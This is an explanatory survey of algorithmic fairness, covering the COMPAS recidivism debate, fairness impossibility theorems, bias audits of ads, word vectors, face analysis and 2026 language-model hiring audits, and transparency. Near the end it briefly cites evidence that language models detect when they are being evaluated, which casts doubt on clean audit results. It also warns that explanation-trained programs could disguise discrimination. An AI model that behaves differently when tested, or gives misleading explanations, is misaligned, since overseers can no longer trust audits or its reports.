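Journalists at ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, tested the scores on defendants in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

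A defendant counted as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, which is the period that Northpointe's own guide gives for the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. The journalists treated any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a flag. For 7,214 defendants they had a full two years of records. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows. (A "positive" here is a flag, which is bad for the person, unlike in the loan examples.)

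| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged as higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than their Black counterparts to go unflagged. Northpointe replied that the tool was racially neutral because about 60% of flagged defendants in both groups reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica added that the scores were calibrated. Among defendants with a score of 7, for example,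 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times higher.

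Both sides had their figures right. What remained open was whether a better tool could have satisfied both of them.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that it could not, so long as the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes. Her argument needs only the definitions of the rates. Let p be a group's base rate, and write PPV, FPR and FNR for the positive predictive value and the two error rates. As shares of the whole group, the correct flags are p × (1 − FNR) and the false flags are (1 − p) × FPR. The PPV fixes the ratio between them, because there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Putting these together gives

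FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates have to differ. The only exception is a PPV of 100%, which means there are no false positives.

Comparing two groups shows the size of the effect. The first is the 1,000 people in the background section's example, and the second is another 1,000 people, of whom only 200 will reoffend.

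| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

In both groups, the tool wrongly flags one person for every four it flags correctly. The first group has more reoffenders, so it also gets more false flags, and it has fewer people who will not reoffend. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

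A developer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. One option is to lower the first group's rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%. That allows 25 false flags, and so only 100 correct ones, and the tool misses 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Another is to raise the second group's rate to 20% and keep catching 80% of its reoffenders. The tool then makes 160 false flags and 160 correct ones, so only half of the people it flags in that group reoffend.

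Chouldechova thought that letting the PPV differ between races might be the best choice, at least in some cases, and that a court could do this by setting a separate cut-off for each race. Keeping the PPV equal at 59% while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that when she reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups, the PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. If this lowered the Black false positive rate to the white rate of 23%, her equation implies that the tool would miss about half of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

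How much the error rates matter depends on what a court does with a flag. Suppose everyone with a flag gets a penalty t_max and everyone else gets t_min. Chouldechova showed that, among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of Black and white defendants differ by

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR_Black − FPR_white).

If a flag adds a year in jail, ProPublica's rates imply that among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants. A higher false positive rate may be an advantage to a group if a flag instead leads to help with housing or addiction.

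### The theorem about scores

COMPAS gives a score, and a flag appears only once somebody picks a threshold. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, hoped at first that a better-designed score could avoid the conflict. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it could not. They considered scores between 0 and 1 and asked for three things:

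- Calibration within groups. Among the people in each group with a score of v, a fraction v has the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class. People who do have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal false positive and false negative rates from yes-or-no flags to scores. Northpointe's defenders relied on calibration, while ProPublica's complaint was about balance.

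The proof takes a few lines. Take a group with base rate p. If 100 of its members have a score of 0.3, calibration means that 30 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every score, so the group's total score equals its number of positives, and its average score is p. Now let x be the average score of the group's negatives and y the average score of its positives. The group's average is then (1 − p)x + py, which gives

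(1 − p)x + py = p.

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the equation becomes x + y = 1 for the first group and 4x + y = 1 for the second. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Any two different base rates give the same result. All negatives must then score 0 and all positives 1, which is perfect prediction.

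If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone the shared base rate as their score would then satisfy all three conditions, but a judge would learn nothing from it about any particular defendant.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates of risk. A county that dropped COMPAS and went back to human judgement would face the same conflict but have less data for detecting it.

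### The cost of equal treatment in Broward County

A court that accepts the trade-off still has to know what it gives up with each choice. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated this with ProPublica's data in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). They took 3,377 Black and white defendants and trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. Then they imagined a county that detains 30% of defendants before trial and aims to prevent as much violent crime as it can.

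"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" proves that without any fairness requirement, the best rule is a single risk threshold for everyone. Under that rule, Broward County, Florida, would detain 39% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who would not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 31% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

To satisfy a fairness requirement with the least harm to public safety, the county generally needs different risk thresholds for different races. Because it still detains 30% of defendants, it releases a higher-risk person for each lower-risk person it newly detains.

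| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (equal detention rates) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person.

These harms are real, but they depend on how the study frames the choice. It holds the county's jail population fixed and treats all violent crimes as equally serious and all detentions as equally harmful, even the detention of a parent who is the only carer for her children. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues point out that a county could also raise the threshold for detention and wrongly detain fewer people of every race, collect better data, or replace jail with supervision so that mistakes do less harm.

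The study also relies on arrest records, which miss many offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Policing can also introduce racial bias into these records. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues think this matters less for violent crime, where the racial make-up of people arrested matches that of the offenders victims report.

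Separate thresholds also face a legal obstacle, because a Black defendant may be released while an equally risky white defendant stays in jail. US courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to such a rule, and Corbett-Davies and his colleagues count this in favour of a single threshold.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Some of the conflicting criteria may not be requirements of fairness at all, as the philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines that people each receive a coin at random and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could make better predictions.

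In an example from Hedden, each person has a coin labelled with its probability of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads when the label is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden lists, the algorithm satisfies only calibration, even though the base rates are equal. Because he considers the algorithm fair, he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

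The error rates differ because room B has more borderline coins, those with a probability close to one half. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues make the same point about defendants. A group's error rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group, so two groups can have different error rates even when a court applies the same threshold to everyone.

Calibration alone is a weak safeguard. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant. The county detains anyone with a risk of 30% or more, and 20% of each race reoffends. The official uses what he knows about Black defendants to give them risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores what he knows about white defendants and gives them all 20%. His scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but he detains only Black defendants. The discrimination would be visible in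 the error rates, since his false positive rate for white defendants is zero. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not enough for fairness and accepts that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness.

Some of Hedden's critics doubt that his example carries over to people. Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, in a reply summarised in *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023). One important difference is that the coin's label contains everything anyone could know about how it will land, whereas what a court knows about a defendant depends on which questions the developer asked and how well the model uses the answers. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues slightly outperformed COMPAS in Broward County with a standard statistical model, so some of COMPAS's mistakes were avoidable. If the avoidable mistakes fall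 mostly on one group, that group is, as Nathan Srebro put it to ProPublica, "paying the price for the uncertainty".

Hedden's example seems to refute the claim that fair predictions always have equal error rates. It doesn't show whether the gap in error rates in Broward County was unfair, because that depends on where the differences in risk, arrests and data came from.

### Approximate fairness and longer checklists

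The impossibility results concern exact equality, which is rarely needed in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) argues that the theorem therefore matters less than people think. If small differences are allowed, many models have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. Chouldechova had similarly found that letting positive predictive values differ slightly in the COMPAS data allowed a wide range of error rates.

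This is consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and his colleagues that satisfying their conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The theorem requires the exceptions to shrink to nothing as the margin does, but it leaves a good deal of room for them at a margin of five or ten percentage points. How much room depends mainly on the base rates. When Chouldechova equalised the errors in Broward County, where the base rates are 51% and 39%, the PPVs ended up 10 points apart. In the 1,000-person case, with base rates of 50% and 20%, equal error rates of 20% leave the PPVs 30 points apart. Some courts might accept a gap of 10 points, but 30 is hard to call approximately fair.

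A more recent paper, *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), proves that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. Most criteria compare two groups' averages of some quantity, such as the share of people flagged. The paper represents the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and a model passes if that distance is zero. A model can pass ten criteria while the groups still differ in a direction that none of the ten measures. This holds even when base rates are equal.

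The proof sets a very high standard for fairness, because any difference between the groups' data violates some criterion. By that standard, Hedden's two rooms are unfair because their coins differ. The theorem is more useful as a warning to auditors that a system can pass all their tests and still treat the groups differently in ways they did not check. Adding well-chosen criteria helps by reducing the largest difference that can go undetected.

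Smola and Smola also show a limit of methods that try to remove group information from the data before training. When base rates differ, features cannot predict the outcome if they contain no information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome. Features that only partly hide the group can still help predict the outcome, but the larger the gap in base rates, the more fairness a developer has to give up for the same predictive power.

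### The institution around the score

All of these results treat a risk tool as something with inputs and outputs. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this is the wrong object to study, because fairness is a property of a whole social and legal system, such as a court with its judges, rules and jails. They call applying the word to a piece of software inside that system an "abstraction error" and describe five traps that follow from it.

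The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system. A developer might promise that a tool's thresholds keep the racial disparity below some percentage. But in most places the score is only a recommendation, which judges may follow in some cases and ignore in others. If they depart from it more often for one race, the thresholds can't guarantee the promised limit.

Something like this happened in Kentucky, where introducing risk assessment helped white defendants more than Black defendants, according to research cited in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025). The tool was no more biased than the judges had been. But judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient about bail when they got the scores, while judges in racially mixed cities changed less, a difference that an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

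The formalism trap is the assumption that mathematics can settle what fairness means. Selbst and his colleagues argue that the choice between conflicting definitions must depend on the setting. An employer who screens résumés can tolerate false positives, which lead to an extra interview, while in criminal justice a false positive can keep someone in jail. They also argue that fairness in law is largely about procedure. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same.

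The theorems still hold despite this criticism, but it changes how one should respond to them. When the criteria conflict, a court can change what happens to people who are flagged instead of searching for a better score.

Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, has since asked whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people for crimes they might commit is open to objection whatever their race, and so is using a score that defendants cannot understand or challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such objections non-comparative, because they do not depend on how anyone else fares. Narayanan points to a study that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. From their answers, the study concluded that detention is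 justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify them. If that is right, most such detention should stop, and the choice between equal error rates and calibration is a minor question.

He sees the same problem in hiring, where vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether it predicts job performance. Such software could pass any test of equal error rates and still be useless. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that it gave a candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

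Narayanan wants researchers to study the whole organisation that makes the decisions, including its goals, its staff and the ways people can appeal. This is much harder to measure than a false positive rate, and he accepts that metrics are useful. The textbook treats them as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system but should never serve as constraints to satisfy. He also credits public pressure over fairness with some real changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. Many scholars believe that such small fixes delay deeper reforms, but Narayanan concedes that this is hard to test.

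## Measuring bias in advertising, language and face analysis

ProPublica could use public records to check COMPAS, but private companies rarely release similar records. Researchers who wanted to examine commercial systems therefore adapted a method from social science, in which an investigator submits cases that differ only in the trait of interest and compares the responses. An algorithm audit applies this method to software. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had used the original method to study employers in a 2004 paper. They answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, and applicants with typically white names were 50% more likely to get an interview.

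### Adverts for arrest records and executive jobs

The audit in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) began with a search for "Latanya Sweeney", her own name, which brought up an advert suggesting that she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, which sells public records, had no arrest record for her. It had arrest records for two women called Kristen, but searches for their names showed none of its adverts.

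To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney took 63 first names that are much more common among either Black or white Americans. She collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names and searched for each on Google and on the Reuters website, where Google also supplied the adverts. On Reuters, 60% of Instant Checkmate's adverts for Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% for white-identifying names. On Google, 92% of the company's adverts for Black-identifying names suggested a criminal record, compared with 80% for white-identifying names. Both differences were statistically significant. Google also showed the company's adverts 366 times for Black-identifying names and 66 times for white-identifying names.

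Sweeney applied the four-fifths rule to these figures, although the rule covers only employment. If a neutral advert counts as the favourable outcome, the ratio was 77% on Reuters and 40% on Google, both below the 80% threshold. Some individual names were exceptions. Dustin, a mostly white name, drew an "arrest" advert 81% of the time on Reuters.

She could not establish the cause. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, the difference probably arose in how Google chose among the texts. A system that favours texts that get more clicks would produce this pattern, without anyone at either company intending it, if readers clicked on ads mentioning arrest more often when they appeared beside a Black name.

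Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used simulated people instead of names. Their program, AdFisher, ran 1,000 automated browsers in batches of ten. It set half of them to "female" and half to "male" on the page where Google lets users edit their advertising profile. All of them then visited 100 websites about employment and recorded the adverts shown on the Times of India's site.

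AdFisher trained a classifier on 900 of the browsers to guess the gender setting from the adverts. On the other 100, the classifier was right 93% of the time. To rule out luck, AdFisher shuffled the gender labels within each batch a million times, and the shuffled labels almost never matched the guesses as well as the real ones did. The clearest difference was in a pair of adverts from a career coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs, which Google showed 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women.

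This was the only one of five experiments on gender to find a significant difference. When Datta and his colleagues repeated it two months later, in July 2014, the coaching adverts had almost disappeared. They appeared 48 times, always to men, which was too few to be conclusive. The study therefore shows that the gender setting could change which job adverts a person saw, but not how often it did. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the advertiser, Google or some interaction between them was responsible, because outside auditors can observe only a system's inputs and outputs.

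A result about privacy held up better. Adverts for a rehabilitation centre appeared 3,309 times in browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse, and never in the control group. Google's profile page, which let people see what the company had inferred about them, listed no interests for any of these browsers. Three variations on the experiment gave the same result.

### Word vectors and the association test

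Other researchers looked for bias in the components companies use to build software. One of the most common components in the mid-2010s was the word vector, or word embedding, a list of numbers, typically 300, that represents a word. A program counts which words occur near each other in a huge amount of text, then assigns the numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

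Subtracting one word's vector from another's also captures some relationships between words. The difference between "man" and "king" is roughly the same as the difference between "woman" and "queen", so a program can solve the analogy by arithmetic. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic on vectors trained on Google News completed the title's analogy with "homemaker". They worried about uses such as web search, where two students' pages might differ only in the names John and Mary. A search engine using these vectors might rank John's page higher for "computer science" because the vector for that phrase is closer to male names.

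A single analogy could be a fluke, so Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan built a systematic test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They modelled it on psychology's Implicit Association Test, which times people as they pair concepts. Most people are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the reverse, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely a person associates the concepts.

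The version for word vectors replaces speed with cosine similarity. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of one word w with the attributes is

s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over A) − (average of cos(w, b) over B).

This is positive if w is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size is then

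d = [(average of s over X) − (average of s over Y)] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together),

which cannot exceed 2. To get a p-value, the test divides the target words into two equal sets in other ways and counts how often the difference comes out larger than the real one.

Caliskan and her colleagues found every human bias they looked for when they ran the test on ready-made word vectors built from a web crawl of 840 billion words. They used the psychologists' word lists, with a few rare names removed.

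| Comparison | d in people | d in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, with pleasant or unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| White or Black Americans' names, with pleasant or unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names, with career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Science or arts, with male or female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young or old people's names, with pleasant or unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

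The effects in both columns point in the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable because the human figures describe variation among people and the word-vector figures describe variation among words. The 1.81 for careers therefore does not mean that the vectors contain more gender bias than the public holds. The names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés showed the same racial pattern, with an effect size of 1.28 or 1.50 depending on the list of pleasant words.

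The vectors also held accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the association of a job's name with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of American workers in that job who were women. The test cannot distinguish a prejudice from a true statistic about an unequal society. The same researchers had concluded in the first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), that prejudice differs from other learned associations only in its harmful consequences, so no algorithm could remove it unaided.

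### Removing gender from word vectors

Bolukbasi and his colleagues were more hopeful, at least about gender. Their main procedure has four steps.

1. Find the gender direction. They took ten pairs such as she–he, woman–man and mother–father, computed the difference within each pair, and used a standard statistical method (principal component analysis) to find the one direction, g, that best summarises all ten.
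2. Decide which words may keep their gender. They picked 218 words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", and trained a classifier to find more. This gave 6,449 out of 3 million, and the rest counted as neutral.
3. Neutralise. For each neutral word, subtract the part of its vector that lies along g, and rescale the remainder to length 1.
4. Equalise. For each chosen pair, such as grandmother and grandfather, make the two vectors identical except along g, where they get equal and opposite values.

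If vectors had only two numbers, the first measuring gender, "nurse" might be (0.6, 0.8). Neutralising turns it into (0, 0.8), and rescaling makes it (0, 1). After all four steps, a neutral word such as "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

To test the result, they had a program generate the 150 best analogies to "she is to he" and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. The share of analogies that at least half the workers judged to be gender stereotypes fell from 19% before the procedure to 6% after it. Given "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors produced "nurse" and the altered ones "physician". Scores on three standard tests of the vectors' quality hardly changed.

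"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" also described indirect bias. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football" in the embedding, presumably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. The paper's debiasing procedure appeared to reduce this kind of bias, but the researchers had no way to measure by how much.

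In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender bias remained in word vectors after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, excluding words gendered by definition, and used a clustering algorithm to split their debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. Caliskan's association tests for gender, run with men's and women's names, still gave significant results. A second debiasing method, which tried to keep gender out of the vectors during training, did no better overall.

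This is because the procedure changes one direction out of 300. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg pointed out that a program screening résumés could learn to prefer men from words like these, which again act as proxies for gender, without using an explicitly gendered word.

Their result is strong evidence that the debiased vectors were not neutral, but some of the remaining difference between male- and female-biased words reflects ordinary meaning. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful set of vectors will put such words in different places. A method that made the two groups indistinguishable would probably also remove much of the information the vectors hold about clothes and sport.

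### Gender Shades

Bias in face analysis was hard to measure, partly because nobody had suitable pictures to test with. In *Gender Shades*, a paper from the first FAT* conference, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one standard face dataset and 86.2% of another. A system could therefore score well on either dataset while failing badly on dark-skinned women.

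The researchers built a more balanced set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers classed types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

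In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through services that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers. The services labeled each face male or female. The table gives the share of each group that they mislabeled.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
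| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Reporting error rates by sex and by skin type separately would have hidden how concentrated the errors were. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, and nearly all of those it misclassified were women.

One possible explanation was photograph quality, since the pictures from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This makes photograph quality an unlikely explanation, but it does not prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that face shape or gender presentation might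 also differ from what was in the companies' training data, which none of the companies described.

The study tested guesses about gender, not the matching of faces to identities that police forces use, so its error rates do not carry over to wrongful arrests. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service misclassified the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the service from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%.

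The contrast suggests that publicly naming a company gets it to fix its errors. It does not prove this, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they might have been improving too. The speed of the repairs does show that the errors were technically avoidable.

### Audits of language models in 2026

Large language models have since replaced fixed word vectors in most uses, which made the 2016 debiasing procedure largely obsolete. A language model computes a new vector for each word from the sentence around it, so there is no single vector for "nurse" to correct. Researchers still test language models for biased associations, however. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Bai and colleagues, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

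Researchers still use Bertrand and Mullainathan's design almost unchanged. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical version, in which researchers give a model identical résumés under different names and ask how qualified each candidate is. Such audits also have a legal use, because New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

The direction of the bias has changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models, each on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and the 2026 model showed no gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gender difference. After a model has learned from text, developers train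 it further to shape its behaviour. The paper suggests that this later training first overcorrected the bias in the text, then came closer to neutrality. This explanation fits the dates, but comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of one stage of training.

Gaps this small are also hard to measure. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) finds that the effects of the audit instrument can be about as large as demographic bias, so a difference of half a point may reflect the test as much as the model. It cites evidence that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. This casts doubt on any audit that finds no bias, because résumés that are identical except for the names look a lot like a test.

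Bias can also enter before the decision, when a model summarises résumés for someone else to assess. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million such summaries, changing only the candidates' names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries and especially with open-source models. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. An audit that compares average selection rates could miss this instability because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, even though a worse summary can still harm an individual candidate.

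*Monocultural Biases* describes a problem that audits of a single system cannot detect. Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 3% of people who apply to all five are rejected by all of them, but that rises to half if the employers use the same model and it always gives the same person the same result. Different models that share biases can have a similar but milder effect, and the paper finds that correlated biases across models lead to unequal rates of exclusion from the whole market. Each employer's selection rates could pass the four-fifths rule even if members of one group were much more likely to be rejected by every employer.

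## What transparency meant and who it was for

Audits like Sweeney's and Datta's can show that a system treats people differently but rarely why. Transparency was the demand to see more than an outside auditor can. In practice, people used the word for at least five things. A bank that turns down a loan applicant could

- tell her that a program made the decision;
- publish the program's code and the data it learned from;
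- publish a document describing the system's purpose, performance and known weaknesses;
- use a model simple enough for a person to follow;
- give her the reason for this particular refusal.

A bank can do any of these without the others. It could publish all its code without helping her understand its decision, or give her an accurate reason for the decision and keep the code secret.

### Sources of opacity and kinds of audience

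The sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), which Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) outlines: companies and governments keep systems secret, most people cannot read code, and some models work on such a scale that even their builders cannot follow how they reach a result. A law that forces companies to publish their code removes the secrecy but leaves the other two sources in place.

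Whether a disclosure is useful also depends on who receives it. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) listed eight kinds of transparency, each with its own audience and purpose. A developer wants to find and fix problems. A user may want to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar circumstances, or to check one decision and challenge it. An expert investigating a driverless car's crash needs the stored data and every logical step, so that someone can assign legal liability. Those records would be little help to a passenger deciding whether to get into the car.

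Two of Weller's eight kinds mainly benefit the company that gives the explanation. It may want customers to feel comfortable enough to keep using the product, or to click through and buy something. Weller illustrates the danger with a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in. When they said they were in a rush, 94% did. But 93% also agreed when the researchers said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. A company might soothe its users in the same way. (The empty reason worked only for small favours. When the researchers asked to make many copies, it did no better than giving no reason, so it might not satisfy someone who has just lost a loan.)

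### What it means to understand a model

Researchers who promised "interpretable" models rarely defined the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed their papers and concluded that they used it to mean several different things, though he found a common motive. The usual measures of a model are calculated from only its predictions and the right answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something that those measures don't capture. For example, an employer wants a hiring program to pick productive people, but also to be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to express ethics or legality as a formula.

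Some of the motives for interpretability were themselves vague. Many papers said that people need interpretability to trust a model. Lipton replied that if trust just means confidence that the model is accurate, a test of accuracy is enough. But accuracy on past records is not enough to justify trust in a crime forecast that reproduces the racial bias in those records.

Lipton separated three levels at which a model can be transparent:

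- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- Algorithmic transparency applies to the training method. Researchers can prove, for instance, that training a linear model will always arrive at the same single solution, which they could not do for deep networks.

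These distinctions undermine the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs in their head, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. To match a deep network's accuracy, linear models also often need inputs processed so heavily that they become hard to interpret. Even a readable weight can mislead. Lipton notes that a model may associate flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

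People are not transparent at any of these levels. They explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. Post-hoc explanations of models, such as those LIME produces, have the same weakness. Lipton warns of the danger with the example of college admissions, where officials have credited applicants with "leadership" or "originality" in ways that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A program trained to give explanations that people find satisfying could learn to do the same.

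Researchers still use the vocabulary of this period, but they have not agreed on one meaning for interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls interpretability an ill-defined concept and sorts the models it compares by Lipton's three levels.

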